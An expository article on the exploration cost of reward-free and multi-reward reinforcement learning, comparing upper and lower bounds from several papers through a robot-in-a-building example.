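In the lift example, a robot that knows the reward also knows what each floor is worth. In a longer episode it doesn't, because what it can earn after reaching floor 3 may depend on doors it has never tried. It might therefore seem that a single-reward learner needs the whole distribution too.

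When the reward is fixed before the robot explores, the best attainable value of each state doesn't depend on what the robot records. These values therefore have no tendency to be high for states whose probabilities the record overstates. The robot has to estimate the values, and its errors in them can line up with its errors in the probabilities, but the effect is a product of two small errors, which shrinks faster than either of them. When the reward comes after the record, the values themselves can line up with the errors in the probabilities.

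The formulas of Ménard and colleagues show the difference. Besides RF-Express they propose a single-reward learner, BPI-UCBVI. Its main exploration bonus shrinks as 1/√n and contains the factor

β* = ln(3SAH/δ) + ln(8e(n + 1)),

under the square root. A further bonus shrinks as 1/n and contains

β = ln(3SAH/δ) + S · ln(8e(n + 1)).

In the building, with δ = 0.01 and 100 visits, β* is about 26 and β is about 7,700. BPI-UCBVI uses β only in the bonus that shrinks quickly, whereas RF-Express has to use it throughout.

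The quickly fading bonus still matters when ε is large. Ménard and colleagues prove the single-reward rate for BPI-UCBVI only when ε is at most 1/S², which is one in a million for the building. The comparison at ε = 0.2 therefore uses the bound for MVP, which has no such restriction.

### Could a cleverer agent manage with less?

An agent that knows the whole distribution accurately can choose well for every reward, but choosing well may not require that much knowledge. If the record overstated the chance of reaching floor 1 by the same amount for both lifts, the robot would still pick the right lift.

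Jin and colleagues proved that the agent's choices under many different rewards reveal which of a very large number of possible distributions is the true one. To choose well under all those rewards, the agent must have collected enough data to tell these distributions apart. Jin and colleagues used this indirect argument because, they say, they could not show directly that good policies require an accurate distribution.

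The construction starts with a single state that leads to 2n end states. Only this state has unknown transitions, and the factor S comes from the number of states it can lead to. In earlier lower bounds, the factor came from having to learn where each of S states led. Under each action, half of the end states have probability (1 + b)/2n each and the other half have probability (1 − b)/2n each, where b is a small bias. The agent doesn't know which half each action makes more likely.

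With four floors and b = 0.2, each lift reaches each of its two favoured floors with probability 0.3 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. Suppose the right lift favours floors 1 and 2, while the left lift favours either floors 1 and 3 or floors 1 and 4. Suppose also that the reward is 1 on floor 1, 1/3 on floor 2, 2/3 on floor 3 and 0 on floor 4. The right lift's expected reward is 0.533. The left lift's is 0.567 if it favours floors 1 and 3, and 0.500 if it favours floors 1 and 4. A competent robot therefore takes the left lift in the first case and the right lift in the second, so anyone who sees its choice can tell which floors the left lift favours without looking at its record.

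The general recipe works in the same way. Let v(s) be 1 if end state s belongs to the half that a pattern v favours, and −1 if it doesn't. To test the guess that action a follows pattern v, use the reward

½ + ⅓ v(s) + ⅙ w(s),

where w is a possible pattern for some rival action. If the guess is right, action a is worth about ½ + b/3, and no rival is worth more than about ½ + b/6. If the guess is wrong, action a is worth only about ½. A rival whose true pattern is w is then worth ½ + b/6 and beats it. The guess is right if the agent prefers action a for every choice of w, and wrong if it doesn't. In the lift example, v favours floors 1 and 3, and w favours floors 1 and 2.

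These values are only approximate because two patterns may not overlap by exactly half. Jin and colleagues therefore use a packing, a collection of patterns in which any two agree on 45 to 55 per cent of the end states. An agent whose policies are within b/24 of optimal then always passes the test for the right pattern and fails it for the others.

### How many trips it takes to tell the patterns apart

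Two patterns drawn at random agree on about half of the end states, and the probability that they agree on a noticeably different fraction falls exponentially as n grows. A packing can therefore contain M patterns with ln M proportional to n.

Each trip reveals very little about the pattern because the robot is only slightly more likely to reach a favoured floor than another one. On average, a trip provides at most b² units of information, measured in natural logarithms, and identifying one of M patterns takes about ln M units. A lift can favour two of four floors in six ways, and ln 6 is about 1.8, so with b = 0.2 the robot needs on the order of 1.8/0.04 = 45 trips. For 1,000 floors, there are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to favour half of them. The logarithm of that number is about 690, so the same calculation gives about 17,000 trips.

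Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a proof. An agent that identifies the right patterns with probability at least 1 − p must try each action, on average, at least

[(1 − p) ln M − ln 2] / b²

times. With ln M proportional to n, and A actions to learn about, the total is of order nA/b². For a reward known in advance, telling whether one lift is better than another by b takes about 1/b² trips, however many floors there are.

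### From one lobby to a whole building

This accounts for one factor of S. The other comes from repeating the problem. Jin and colleagues put n copies of it at the ends of a branching tree. In the building, the robot would walk through a series of forks to one of n halls. The robot knows where each fork leads, but each hall has its own A lifts, whose patterns it doesn't know. All the lifts go to the same 2n floors. There are fewer than 4n forks, halls and floors in total, so n can be at least S/8. The thousand-location building has room for 127 forks, 128 halls and 256 floors.

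In each episode the robot visits one hall and takes one lift, and it learns nothing about the lifts in other halls. It can't stick to a few halls it knows well, because the rewards give 1 for passing through one designated hall. The lifts are so nearly uniform that they change the expected total reward on the floors by at most 1/8 in either direction, so going to another hall can't make up for missing the designated one. If the permitted shortfall is at most 1/4, the robot must pass through the designated hall in at least half of its episodes, and it must choose a good lift there. Any hall may be the designated one, so the robot has to learn about all n of them. The total grows to n²A/b², which is of order S²A/b².

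The episode length matters because the robot stays on its floor once it arrives and earns that floor's reward at every remaining step. These steps make up at least half of the episode, and the robot is in the designated hall at least half of the time. A policy within ε of optimal over the whole episode must therefore pick a lift whose reward per step is within 4ε/H of the best. Setting b to a multiple of ε/H gives

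S²AH²/ε² episodes.

The lifts behave the same way at every step in this construction, so the bound also holds for environments with fixed transitions. It applies even to agents that choose at random or use the whole history of the episode.

### Waiting for the right moment

The tree doesn't use transitions that change from step to step, because the robot always reaches the halls at the same step and never sees how the lifts behave at other times.

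Ridel and Cohen changed this by letting the robot wait at the entrance. In their construction, the lifts in each hall follow an independent pattern at every step. When the robot leaves the entrance determines when it reaches a hall, and so which pattern it sees. It still makes only one informative trip per episode. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues had used a waiting state for the same purpose in their single-reward bound.

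The rewards must then make the timing matter. For a chosen step h′, the robot earns 1 for every step it waits before h′, 1 for leaving at h′ in the right direction, and 1 for reaching the designated hall on time. If it leaves too early or too late, or takes a wrong turn at the entrance, it loses at least 1. With ε at most 1/5, a good policy must therefore leave at the right moment and in the right direction in at least four out of five episodes. In those episodes, its average shortfall from that moment on is at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 1/5 this is 1/4, the largest shortfall for which Jin and colleagues state their theorem.

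The departure time can be any of the first H/4 steps, so at least three quarters of the episode remains after it. Each departure time therefore poses a problem about as hard as the original tree, and data from one departure time don't help with another. H/4 problems that each need S²AH²/ε² episodes make a total of order

S²AH³/ε² episodes.

In the building, the robot could leave at any of five times and go to any of 128 halls, so it would have to learn 640 separate sets of lifts.

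Li, Yan and colleagues conjectured this bound in 2024, and Ridel and Cohen proved it in a May 2026 preprint. The bound matches the upper bound for RF-Express in S, A, H and ε.

### The price in the thousand-location building

For the building at ε = 0.2, the rates give 2 × 10¹² episodes to prepare for every reward and 2 × 10⁹ to learn one, a ratio of 1,000. If the robot could run a thousand episodes a second, learning one reward would take 23 days and preparing for every reward would take 63 years. The number of actions, the episode length and the accuracy cancel out of the ratio, so accepting a larger shortfall means both tasks need fewer episodes but leaves the ratio unchanged.

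Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and the theorems behind them have conditions. Ménard and colleagues prove the upper bound for every ε up to 1. Jin and colleagues' lower bound applies to agents that may fail with probability 1/2, and it limits the average number of episodes. It requires at least two actions, S ≥ C log₂ A and H ≥ C log₂ S for an unspecified constant C, and ε no larger than 1/4 or H/48. The condition on S ensures that there are enough patterns, and the condition on H ensures that the robot has plenty of time left after getting through the tree. Ridel and Cohen state nearly the same conditions, with 1/5 in place of 1/4. (Their condition on the episode length has A where it should have H, apparently by mistake.) The building, with ε = 0.2, is just within their limit.

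The printed proofs seem to need stronger assumptions than the theorems state. Jin and colleagues keep the bias b below 1/(8H) to show that the robot can't profitably skip the designated hall, but b has to be 48ε/H when they count trips. Both are possible only if ε is at most 1/384, or about 0.003. Their way of finding patterns also needs a large environment. With ten actions, their inequality guarantees enough patterns only when n is above about 1,900, and since n has to be a power of two, the building would need more than 8,000 locations. Ridel and Cohen rely on the same steps, so these limits apply to their bound too. A better choice of constants might relax both limits. For now, the lower bound is well supported for large environments and small ε, and the factor of 1,000 for this building extrapolates from those cases.

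### How the required certainty changes the price

The lower bound with S² in it says nothing about very small δ, because it already holds for an agent that fails half the time. A more detailed form of the upper bound shows what happens when the agent must be nearly certain to succeed. Up to constants and other logarithms, Ménard and colleagues prove that RF-Express needs

(SAH³/ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

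episodes. The single-reward rate is (SAH³/ε²) · log(1/δ), so the price is

1 + S/log(1/δ).

The round figure of 1,000 for the building comes from setting log(1/δ) to 1. The next table keeps the logarithm. Its values show the trend rather than exact amounts of exploration, because the two terms have different constants.

| Permitted probability of failure, δ | Episodes for one reward | Episodes for every reward | Price |
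|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 435 |
| 0.01 | 9 × 10⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 218 |
| One in a million | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.0 × 10¹² | 73 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5 |

The factor shrinks as δ, the allowed probability of failure, gets smaller. Learning one reward then takes more exploration, while preparing for every reward takes almost the same amount as before. To be safe for all 2^S sets of floors, the agent already has to make the probability of failure for each set extremely small, so reducing δ from 0.1 to one in a million adds only about 12 to a sum that already includes 1,000.

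This helps little in large environments. In the building, the factor drops to 2 only when δ is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is far smaller than anyone would require. But in an environment with ten states, the formula gives a factor of only 1.7 when δ is one in a million.

No algorithm can do much better than the detailed form. Preparing for every reward is at least as hard as preparing for one, so it requires at least the single-reward lower bound, which is of order SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε². The bound of Ridel and Cohen also applies. The exploration needed is therefore at least the larger of the two bounds, which is at least half their sum.

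The comparison depends on choosing a good single-reward learner. A simple method is to run an algorithm with low regret and then pick one of the policies it used at random. Ménard and colleagues calculate that, under the usual guarantee, this method needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/δ², which is a factor of 10,000 at δ = 0.01. By that measure, preparing for every reward would seem to take fewer episodes than learning one. The number of episodes BPI-UCBVI needs grows only as log(1/δ), because it keeps an upper bound on the shortfall of its current policy and stops when that bound falls to ε.

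## How does the price depend on the number of rewards?

The proof that preparing for every reward requires an extra factor of S in exploration uses a set of rewards whose size grows exponentially with S, which is far more objectives than an engineer would have in mind. Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent could explore less if there were only a few rewards, or a single one that it couldn't see until it had finished exploring. Zhang and colleagues soon claimed that it could. Their stated bound for their algorithm, UCBZero, has one factor of S instead of two and grows only logarithmically with the number of hidden rewards, M.

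### Why a thousand rewards cost little more than one

In the lobby with the lifts, the robot needed 265 trips in each lift to be ready for one set of floors and about 35,000 to be ready for all of them. That calculation relied on the union bound: the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For a sealed list of M sets, each may fail with probability at most δ/M, so the number of trips n has to satisfy

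n ≥ [ln M + ln(2/δ)] / (2t²),

where t is the permitted error.

| Sets of floors on the list | Trips in each lift (t = 0.1, δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 265 |
| 1,000 | 610 |
| 1,000,000 | 956 |
| All 2^1000 sets of 1,000 floors | About 35,000 |

The probability of a large error falls exponentially with the number of trips, so 345 more trips make each failure a thousand times less likely, which is enough to cover a thousand times as many rewards.

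If the manager chooses a reward after reading the record, M must equal the number of rewards he might pick, even if the robot uses only one.

The same reasoning covers longer episodes, because the best attainable values for each reward on a sealed list don't depend on the record.

### A Q-learning agent with no reward

UCBZero is a form of Q-learning, a method that keeps one number for each state, action and step and doesn't store transition probabilities. Normally the number estimates how much reward the agent can still earn, but UCBZero treats every reward as zero. All the numbers start at H, and the agent always takes the action with the highest number. After the t-th visit to an action, UCBZero moves that action's number towards the sum of the highest number at the next state and a bonus that shrinks as 1/√t. Because the rewards are all zero, a high number only means there are unfamiliar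 actions ahead.

After exploration, the agent goes through its record again for each reward. It makes the same updates, but includes the sampled rewards and halves the bonus. This gives it one policy for each recorded episode, and it picks one at random to use. The same record works for every reward because the bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action, not on what it earned.

The stated bound is SAH⁵ log M/ε² episodes. For a single task, this is the same order as the bound for the original Q-learning algorithm, which is given the reward while it explores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an agent doesn't necessarily learn faster by pursuing reward while it explores. They also note that one run could replace the separate learners that Jin and colleagues use to reach each state at each step. In the building, that means 20,000 destinations, so log M is about 10.

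However, the proof seems to have a gap. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) write in *Accommodating Picky Customers* that the bound as stated is wrong, and that the fix they know of restores the second factor of S. The problem appears to be a step that averages over past visits to an action, using the value of the agent's current policy. The agent computed that policy from the same visits, so errors in the average and in the value can be correlated, and the usual inequality doesn't apply. Later papers still list the original bound.

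Wu and colleagues also obtain a logarithmic dependence on M without using UCBZero. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and achieves a bound of SAH⁴ log M/ε², although their theorem holds only for "sufficiently small" ε, and they don't specify how small.

### Borrowing pessimism from offline learning

*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removes the remaining excess powers of H from the bound. The agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes when ε is small, provided that the number of rewards on the hidden list is at most polynomial in S, A and H. This is the single-reward rate, so hiding the rewards adds only logarithmic factors to the leading term.

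Li and colleagues treat planning as a problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner works only from a fixed set of data. It can easily misjudge actions that appear only a few times. Suppose the robot has tried the front door 1,000 times and it opened 900 times, while the side door opened on all four attempts. The side door looks perfect in the data, although it really opens only eight times in ten. A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty from each door's observed success rate, and the penalty shrinks with the number of attempts. With a penalty of 0.5/√n, the side door's score falls from 1 to 0.75 and the front door's from 0.9 to 0.88, so the robot chooses the front door.

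Pessimism reduces the amount of data the agent needs. A learner that takes its estimates at face value can be misled by any action that it overrates, so it needs good data on all of them. A pessimistic learner seldom overrates anything. It only has to avoid underrating the best policy by much, so what matters is how well the data cover that one policy. Let d_h(s, a) be the probability that the best policy visits state s and takes action a at step h, and μ_h(s, a) the same probability for the policy that collected the data. After K episodes, the shortfall is at most about

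Σ d_h(s, a) · √(Var_h(s, a) / (K μ_h(s, a))),

where Var_h(s, a) is the variance of the best attainable future value after the action. As in the analysis of RF-Express, the variances contribute at most a factor of order H for any reward, which leaves

H · √( (1/K) · Σ d_h(s, a)/μ_h(s, a) ).

The best policy isn't known during exploration, so the agent has to keep the sum of ratios small for every policy. The log barrier objective limits this sum to about SAH. The shortfall is then at most about H√(SAH/K), and this bound falls to ε when K reaches SAH³/ε². With S times as many episodes, the same procedure covers every possible reward.

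To find a policy with good coverage, the agent first needs rough estimates of the transition probabilities, which it learns one step at a time. For step h, it runs N episodes with a policy that spreads its visits across the states and actions at that step. It then estimates where each action leads and calculates how likely any policy is to be in each state at step h + 1. After doing this for every step, it builds the final exploration policy as a mixture, adding whichever policy the mixture covers worst until the sum of ratios is below 2SAH. In the published algorithm, the agent computes these additions from its existing estimates and collects new data only once per step, although Ridel and Cohen describe each addition as a fresh run of a learning algorithm.

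The rough estimates cause a very large burn-in term. The agent discards its estimate for any action it has tried fewer than about S³A³H³ times at that step, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ times in the building. The discarded actions must not matter to any policy. The exploration policy visits each of them with probability at most about S³A³H³/N. Since the ratios at one step add up to at most 2SA, any other policy visits them with a total probability of at most 2SA times that figure. A visit can reduce the total reward by at most H, and there are H steps, so N has to be about SAH²/ε times the S³A³H³ threshold. Repeating this for each of the H steps gives S⁴A⁴H⁶/ε episodes, which is the burn-in term that Ridel and Cohen list for this algorithm, as do Chen and Zhang. Ridel and Cohen cut it to S²AH⁴/ε with their single run under a changing reward.

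### Rewards known in advance

If the agent can see the list of rewards while it explores, it needs no burn-in. Chen and Zhang's algorithm, from a September 2026 preprint, works in phases, each with K learning episodes. The agent keeps a sampling probability for every reward, starting at 1/M.

Before each learning episode, the agent uses one shared model of the transitions to work out an optimistic value and a candidate policy for each of the M rewards. It then draws one reward at random and follows that reward's candidate policy. What it learns about the lobby doors on the way to the storeroom improves its plans for every other destination. It also records the candidate policies it didn't follow.

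To check how good the candidates are, the agent next reruns each policy from the learning episodes eight times and builds a separate model from the new data. It would tend to overrate the candidates if it judged them on the learning data, because it used those data to choose them. The new model contains only actions that came up often enough during the learning episodes. The agent discards the new data at the end of the phase.

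The agent uses the new model to evaluate all the candidates, including those it never followed, and shrinks the estimates to make them conservative. If it has n fresh samples of an action, it multiplies the estimated future reward after that action by n/(n + 1). The future reward shrinks by 10% with nine samples and by 1% with 99. For actions missing from the new model, the agent counts only the immediate reward. The estimate is slightly too low on average but can be too high in a particular phase. Guaranteeing a low estimate in every phase would take many more samples, but the proof only needs the sum of the overestimates over all phases to be small.

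For each reward, the agent now has an optimistic estimate and a conservative one. The gap between them indicates how much it may still have to learn about that reward. It multiplies the reward's sampling probability by

exp(gap/H)

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With H = 20, a gap of 10 increases a reward's weight by 65% before rescaling and a gap of 1 by only 5%, so the agent spends more of the next phase on the rewards that it understands least. After the last phase, it returns a policy for each reward that picks one of that reward's recorded candidates at random.

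The logarithm of M comes from this reweighting. If the gaps for one reward add up to G over all L phases, its weight before rescaling grows from 1/M to e^(G/H)/M. But the total weight can grow quickly only if the rewards that the agent is sampling have large gaps, and those gaps shrink as it learns. Comparing the two shows that the average gap for any reward is at most about

4 × (average gap, weighted by the sampling probabilities) + H ln M/L.

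The second term falls to ε when L is H ln M/ε, which is about 690 phases for 1,000 rewards in the building. The usual analysis of this kind of reweighting would give a second term of H√(ln M/L), which would need about 69,000 phases to fall to ε. Chen and Zhang get the better result because their gaps are rarely far below zero.

Each phase needs about SAH²/ε learning episodes, or 20 million in the building. Multiplying by the number of phases gives

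SAH³ ln M/ε² = 1.4 × 10¹⁰ episodes.

The eight repetitions bring the total to nine times this figure. The theorem also contains an unspecified constant and the fourth power of a logarithm. For the building at δ = 0.01, that fourth power is about 170,000. The bound holds for every ε up to H because the algorithm builds on MVP, which also has no burn-in term.

Chen and Zhang tested their method in random environments with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps. With 16 rewards, it was the first of five algorithms to bring the average error on the worst reward down to 0.1, after 2,048 episodes. Going from 4 rewards to 128 raised the number of episodes needed from about 1,240 to 3,153, a factor of 2.5. The logarithm of the number of rewards grows by a factor of 3.5 over that range, so the result fits the theory reasonably well. The other four algorithms were at a disadvantage because they explore without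 seeing the rewards. Even so, Ridel and Cohen's algorithm needed fewer episodes than Chen and Zhang's when there were 96 rewards, and the algorithm of Jin and colleagues had a lower error at two of the larger episode counts.

### From one reward to every reward

The lower bound that Zhang and colleagues proved also contains log M, but there the logarithm comes from having to estimate M reward functions from samples. Chen and Zhang show that when the list of rewards is long enough, an agent can't avoid the logarithm even if it sees every reward function in full before exploring.

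They reuse the building in which the robot waits at the entrance, walks through a series of forks to one of many halls and takes a lift from there. In the bound for every reward, a lift could favour any of exponentially many patterns of floors. Here each lift follows one of J patterns known in advance, and the robot only has to find out which one. This takes about ln J units of information per lift, instead of a number proportional to S. Each reward that tests the robot's knowledge is defined by a moment of departure, a hall, two lifts and two patterns, so there are at most SHA²J² such rewards. For a long list, the largest J that fits makes ln J proportional to ln M. Reading the list doesn't help the robot, because the rewards depend only on which patterns are possible, not on which one each lift follows.

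There is a limit to the number of patterns. With S floors, only about e^S patterns (up to a constant in the exponent) can differ enough for the test to work. The lower bound is therefore of order

SAH³ · min(log M, S)/ε²

episodes. Dividing by the single-reward rate gives a price of min(log M, S) for a long list.

In the building, the formula gives 7 times as much exploration for a thousand rewards as for one, 14 times as much for a million and 230 times as much for 10¹⁰⁰. The multiple reaches 1,000 at about 10⁴³⁴ rewards. Beyond that, adding rewards requires no more exploration, because RF-Express already covers all of them with S²AH³/ε² episodes.

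The exploration needed grows with the number of rewards only up to a factor of S, even though a reward function has a separate value for each state, action and step, or 200,000 values in the building. Zhang and colleagues derived a bound for all rewards by rounding these values to a grid and counting the possible reward functions. The logarithm of that count is proportional to SAH, so their bound is S²A²H⁶/ε², with an extra factor of A and several of H. Jin and colleagues avoid the extra factor of A because their grid covers future values, of which there are only S after any one action.

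The theorem behind the lower bound has conditions that the building doesn't meet. It requires ε to be at most 1/192 and M to be at least the square of a constant times SHA². In the building, SHA² is two million, so the list would need more than 10¹² entries even if the constant were 1. As printed, the construction also needs more than 24,000 states when there are ten actions. For a list of 1,000 rewards in an environment of this size, the proven lower bound is still the single-reward rate of 2 × 10⁹ episodes, and the upper bound is 1.4 × 10¹⁰. Both figures leave out constants and other logarithms.

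### What a sealed list costs in the building

The next table compares the upper bounds for 1,000 rewards in the building. It includes ln M in the leading terms and leaves out all other logarithms and constants.

| Permitted shortfall, ε | List known in advance (Chen and Zhang) | Hidden list (Ridel and Cohen) | Hidden list (Li and colleagues) | Every reward (RF-Express) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹² | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10¹² |
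| 0.01 | 5.5 × 10¹² | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.00005 | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |

At ε = 0.2, Ridel and Cohen's bound is 8 × 10¹² episodes, almost all of them burn-in, which is four times what RF-Express needs for every possible reward. A robot with a sealed list of 1,000 destinations would therefore do better to prepare for every reward. The two bounds become equal at an ε of about 1/H, or 0.05, and a short list reduces the number of episodes only below that. The burn-in term in Li and colleagues' bound is so large that the bound stays above RF-Express's until ε falls to about 10⁻¹³.

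The upper bound on exploration for 1,000 rewards is about 7 times the bound for one reward if the robot sees the list, and about 1,000 times if it doesn't. No lower bound shows that hiding the list requires more exploration. Chen and Zhang leave open whether an algorithm for hidden rewards can reach the best rate without a burn-in term. Their method can't explore without the list, because it uses the rewards to decide which policies to follow.

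The older results don't settle the question either. UCBZero's stated bound would be 5.5 × 10¹² episodes even if its proof were sound. The bound of Wu and colleagues would be 2.8 × 10¹¹ episodes, well below the figure for every reward. However, it applies only if 0.2 counts as sufficiently small.

### Objectives with adjustable weights

Engineers often know what they care about but not how much. A passenger in a self-driving car may prefer a steady ride or a fast one, or anything in between. Wu and colleagues study rewards of the form

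r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d,

where r₁ to r_d are fixed objectives and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The agent explores without knowing the weights and must afterwards handle any choice of them. There are infinitely many choices, so log M is infinite and the union bound doesn't apply directly.

But similar weights give similar rewards, so it is enough to cover a fine grid of weights. The number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and its logarithm grows in proportion to d. The number of objectives therefore takes the place of S when it is smaller. For environments with fixed transitions, Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound of

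min(d, S) · SAH³/ε²

episodes for sufficiently small ε, and a lower bound that is smaller by one factor of H. The lower bound takes the hard environment of Jin and colleagues and compresses its many rewards into combinations of d objectives. It uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a large set of points in many dimensions can fit into far fewer with the distances between them almost unchanged.

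The algorithm explores with all the weights set to zero, so it follows only the bonuses for unfamiliar actions. With three objectives in the building, and leaving aside the condition on ε, the upper bound is 6 × 10⁹ episodes. For fixed transitions, learning one reward takes 10⁸ episodes and preparing for every reward takes 10¹¹. The extra factor of H reduces the saving from preparing for only a few objectives, and with more than 50 objectives the best reward-free algorithm has the smaller upper bound.

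The factor d remains even if the agent is told the weights at the start of each episode, as when every passenger states a preference before the ride. Wu and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses the weights, the best possible algorithm has a total shortfall of order √(min(d, S) · SAH²K) over K episodes.

An agent that knows the objectives but not their weights could also use the method of Chen and Zhang, which works when transitions change from step to step and has no burn-in. If the weights of three objectives go up in steps of 0.001, there are 501,501 combinations. Rounding any other weights to the nearest combination lowers the robot's total reward in the building by less than 0.03. Exploring for a known list of that length takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ episodes at ε = 0.2, which is 13 times the single-reward rate. The engineer can then choose the weights after watching the robot, since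 every choice is close to one on the list. The guarantee doesn't cover a fourth objective added later.

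## Why does the price disappear in linear environments?

In a tabular environment, the robot has to learn about every lift separately. If it knows that some lifts resemble each other, it can use trips in one to learn about the others. The usual model for this is the linear MDP, in which d known features describe every action in every state. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove that preparing for every reward in a linear MDP takes no more exploration than preparing for one, apart from powers of the episode length H.

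### Lifts with labels

Suppose a tower has thousands of lifts, all running the same three dispatching programs. Each program picks a floor at random with its own probabilities, which the robot doesn't know. Each lift has a label giving the share of its trips that use each program. If program 1 picks the roof 20% of the time and program 2 picks it 60% of the time, a lift labelled (0.5, 0.5, 0) goes there on 40% of its trips.

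The label is the feature vector φ(s, a) of taking that lift. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) · μ_{h,i}(s′) and r_h(s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) · θ_{h,i},

where the sums run over the d features. The agent knows φ but not μ, which here contains the floor probabilities of each program. The general definition also allows negative entries, as long as the probabilities come out valid and the vectors are not too long. The number of states can be infinite.

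"Every reward" now means every reward that is linear in these features. With three features and 20 steps, the manager can choose only 60 numbers, and he can't reward one lift without rewarding every other lift that has the same label. In a tabular environment, each state-action pair has its own feature, so every reward is linear.

Without this restriction, the factor of S would return. Two features are enough to describe the choice between two lifts in a lobby, even if the lifts go to 1,000 floors. Yet the robot needed more than a hundred times as many trips to prepare for every set of floors as to prepare for one. Wagenmaker and colleagues remark that their method can also handle nonlinear rewards if the agent can look up the reward for every state, action and step. The lobby example shows that this can't hold for all nonlinear rewards at once, though it can for a reward chosen independently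 of the record.

### Uncertainty without visit counts

Suppose V(s′) is the reward the robot can still earn from floor s′. The average of V(s′) after the robot takes a lift is Σ φ_i(s, a) · c_i, where c_i is the average value of the floors that program i chooses. For a given V, the robot therefore needs only the three numbers c_i at each step, however many floors there are. It can estimate them by least squares, choosing the numbers whose weighted sums best match the values of the floors it reached.

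A visit count no longer shows how much the robot knows about a lift, since it may have learned a lot from similar ones. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, measure the uncertainty by

u(s, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ.

The sum runs over the features of all actions recorded at that step, I is the identity matrix, and β again sets the width of the confidence interval. In a tabular environment, the square root equals 1/√(n + 1) after n visits.

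Suppose a tower has only two programs. After the robot takes 99 trips in a lift that always uses program 1, the square root is 0.1 for that lift, 1 for a lift that always uses program 2, and 0.5 for a lift that uses each program half the time. After 99 more trips in the program 2 lift, the square root is 0.1 for both single-program lifts and 0.07 for the mixed one, even though the robot has never entered it.

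Wang and colleagues use u/H as the reward during exploration. In each episode the agent uses least squares to plan for this reward, which leads it towards the actions it knows least about. After exploration, it plans for the real reward in the same way.

To see how much exploration this takes, add up the squares of the square roots over K episodes. At any one step the total can't exceed about 2d log K, because every trip reduces the uncertainty about similar trips. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square roots themselves add up to at most √(dK), leaving out logarithms. Multiplying by β, which is about dH, and by the H steps gives √(d³H⁴K), or √(d³H⁴/K) per episode. This limits what any policy can earn under the exploration reward u/H. The uncertainty u is H times as large, so the shortfall under any linear reward is at most H√(d³H⁴/K). It falls to ε once K reaches

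d³H⁶/ε² episodes.

Linear transitions are essential, since Wang and colleagues also show that exploration can take exponentially long when the optimal values are linear in the features but the transitions are not.

### Collecting less data where visits are rare

Other methods soon lowered the power of H but kept the d³. Wagenmaker and colleagues reduced the d³ to d² by matching the amount of data to how often a policy could need it, as the better tabular algorithms do.

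For each step, their algorithm divides the space of feature vectors into regions by how hard they are to reach. No policy reaches region i with probability above 2^(1−i). In that region, the algorithm allows √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) to be as large as about

γ_i = 2^i · ε/(√d · H²).

For example, no policy reaches region 5 in more than one episode in 16. The permitted uncertainty there is 16 times as large as in region 1, so the agent needs only 1/256 as much data. Each observation takes about 16 times as many episodes to collect, so region 5 needs about a sixteenth as many episodes as region 1.

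To collect the data, the agent rewards itself for reaching feature vectors that are still too uncertain, and runs a single-reward learner called FORCE. After each run, it groups the vectors that have become certain enough into one region and continues with the rest. FORCE's error shrinks when the best attainable value is small, the property Jin and colleagues needed from EULER. Wagenmaker and colleagues calculate that using an ordinary learner instead would raise the total to about d⁴H⁸/ε².

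Region i takes about 2^i · d/γ_i² episodes, which is d²H⁴/(2^i ε²). The sum over all regions is therefore of order d²H⁴/ε², and repeating the procedure for every step gives

d²H⁵/ε² episodes.

There is also a burn-in term of d^4.5 · H⁶/ε.

The agent then plans by least squares, working backwards from the last step. Its β is about H√d, whereas Wang and colleagues need dH. Their algorithm uses data from the same episodes for every step, so errors at one step can be correlated with errors at later steps. Their proof therefore has to cover every possible Λ at the next step, and Λ has d² entries. Wagenmaker and colleagues collect separate data for each step, so their proof has to cover only d coefficients.

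The new β also shows why hiding the reward adds so little. Up to constants and logarithms,

β² = H² · (d + d + log(1/δ)).

The sum for β² contains two d terms. One is needed even when the future values are fixed, because the estimate has to be accurate for every possible label. The other covers the future values under all linear rewards, so preparing for every reward changes β² only by a constant factor. In a tabular environment, the corresponding sum is S + log(1/δ), and the whole S comes from having to cover every reward.

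### Why one known reward already costs d²

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that some linear MDPs require on the order of d²H²/ε² episodes even when the agent knows the reward, so a better analysis could not show that a single reward takes far less exploration, except by powers of H.

The construction works like a door with 100 dials. The robot can turn each dial in either direction, but the squares of the settings must add up to 1. The door has a baseline probability of 0.5 of opening. Turning a dial by x in its right direction adds 0.005x to that probability, and turning it by x in the wrong direction subtracts 0.005x. If the door opens, the robot earns 1 at every remaining step. Otherwise it earns nothing. The robot knows all of this in advance except which direction is right for each dial.

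Turning one dial all the way raises the probability to only 0.505. Turning all 100 by 0.1 in the right directions raises it to 0.55, so a good policy depends on nearly every dial, though each has little effect. Testing one dial alone takes about 1/0.005² = 40,000 episodes, so testing all 100 this way takes 4 million. Testing them together takes about as long, because with every dial at 0.1, each changes the probability by only 0.0005, which takes about 4 million episodes to detect.

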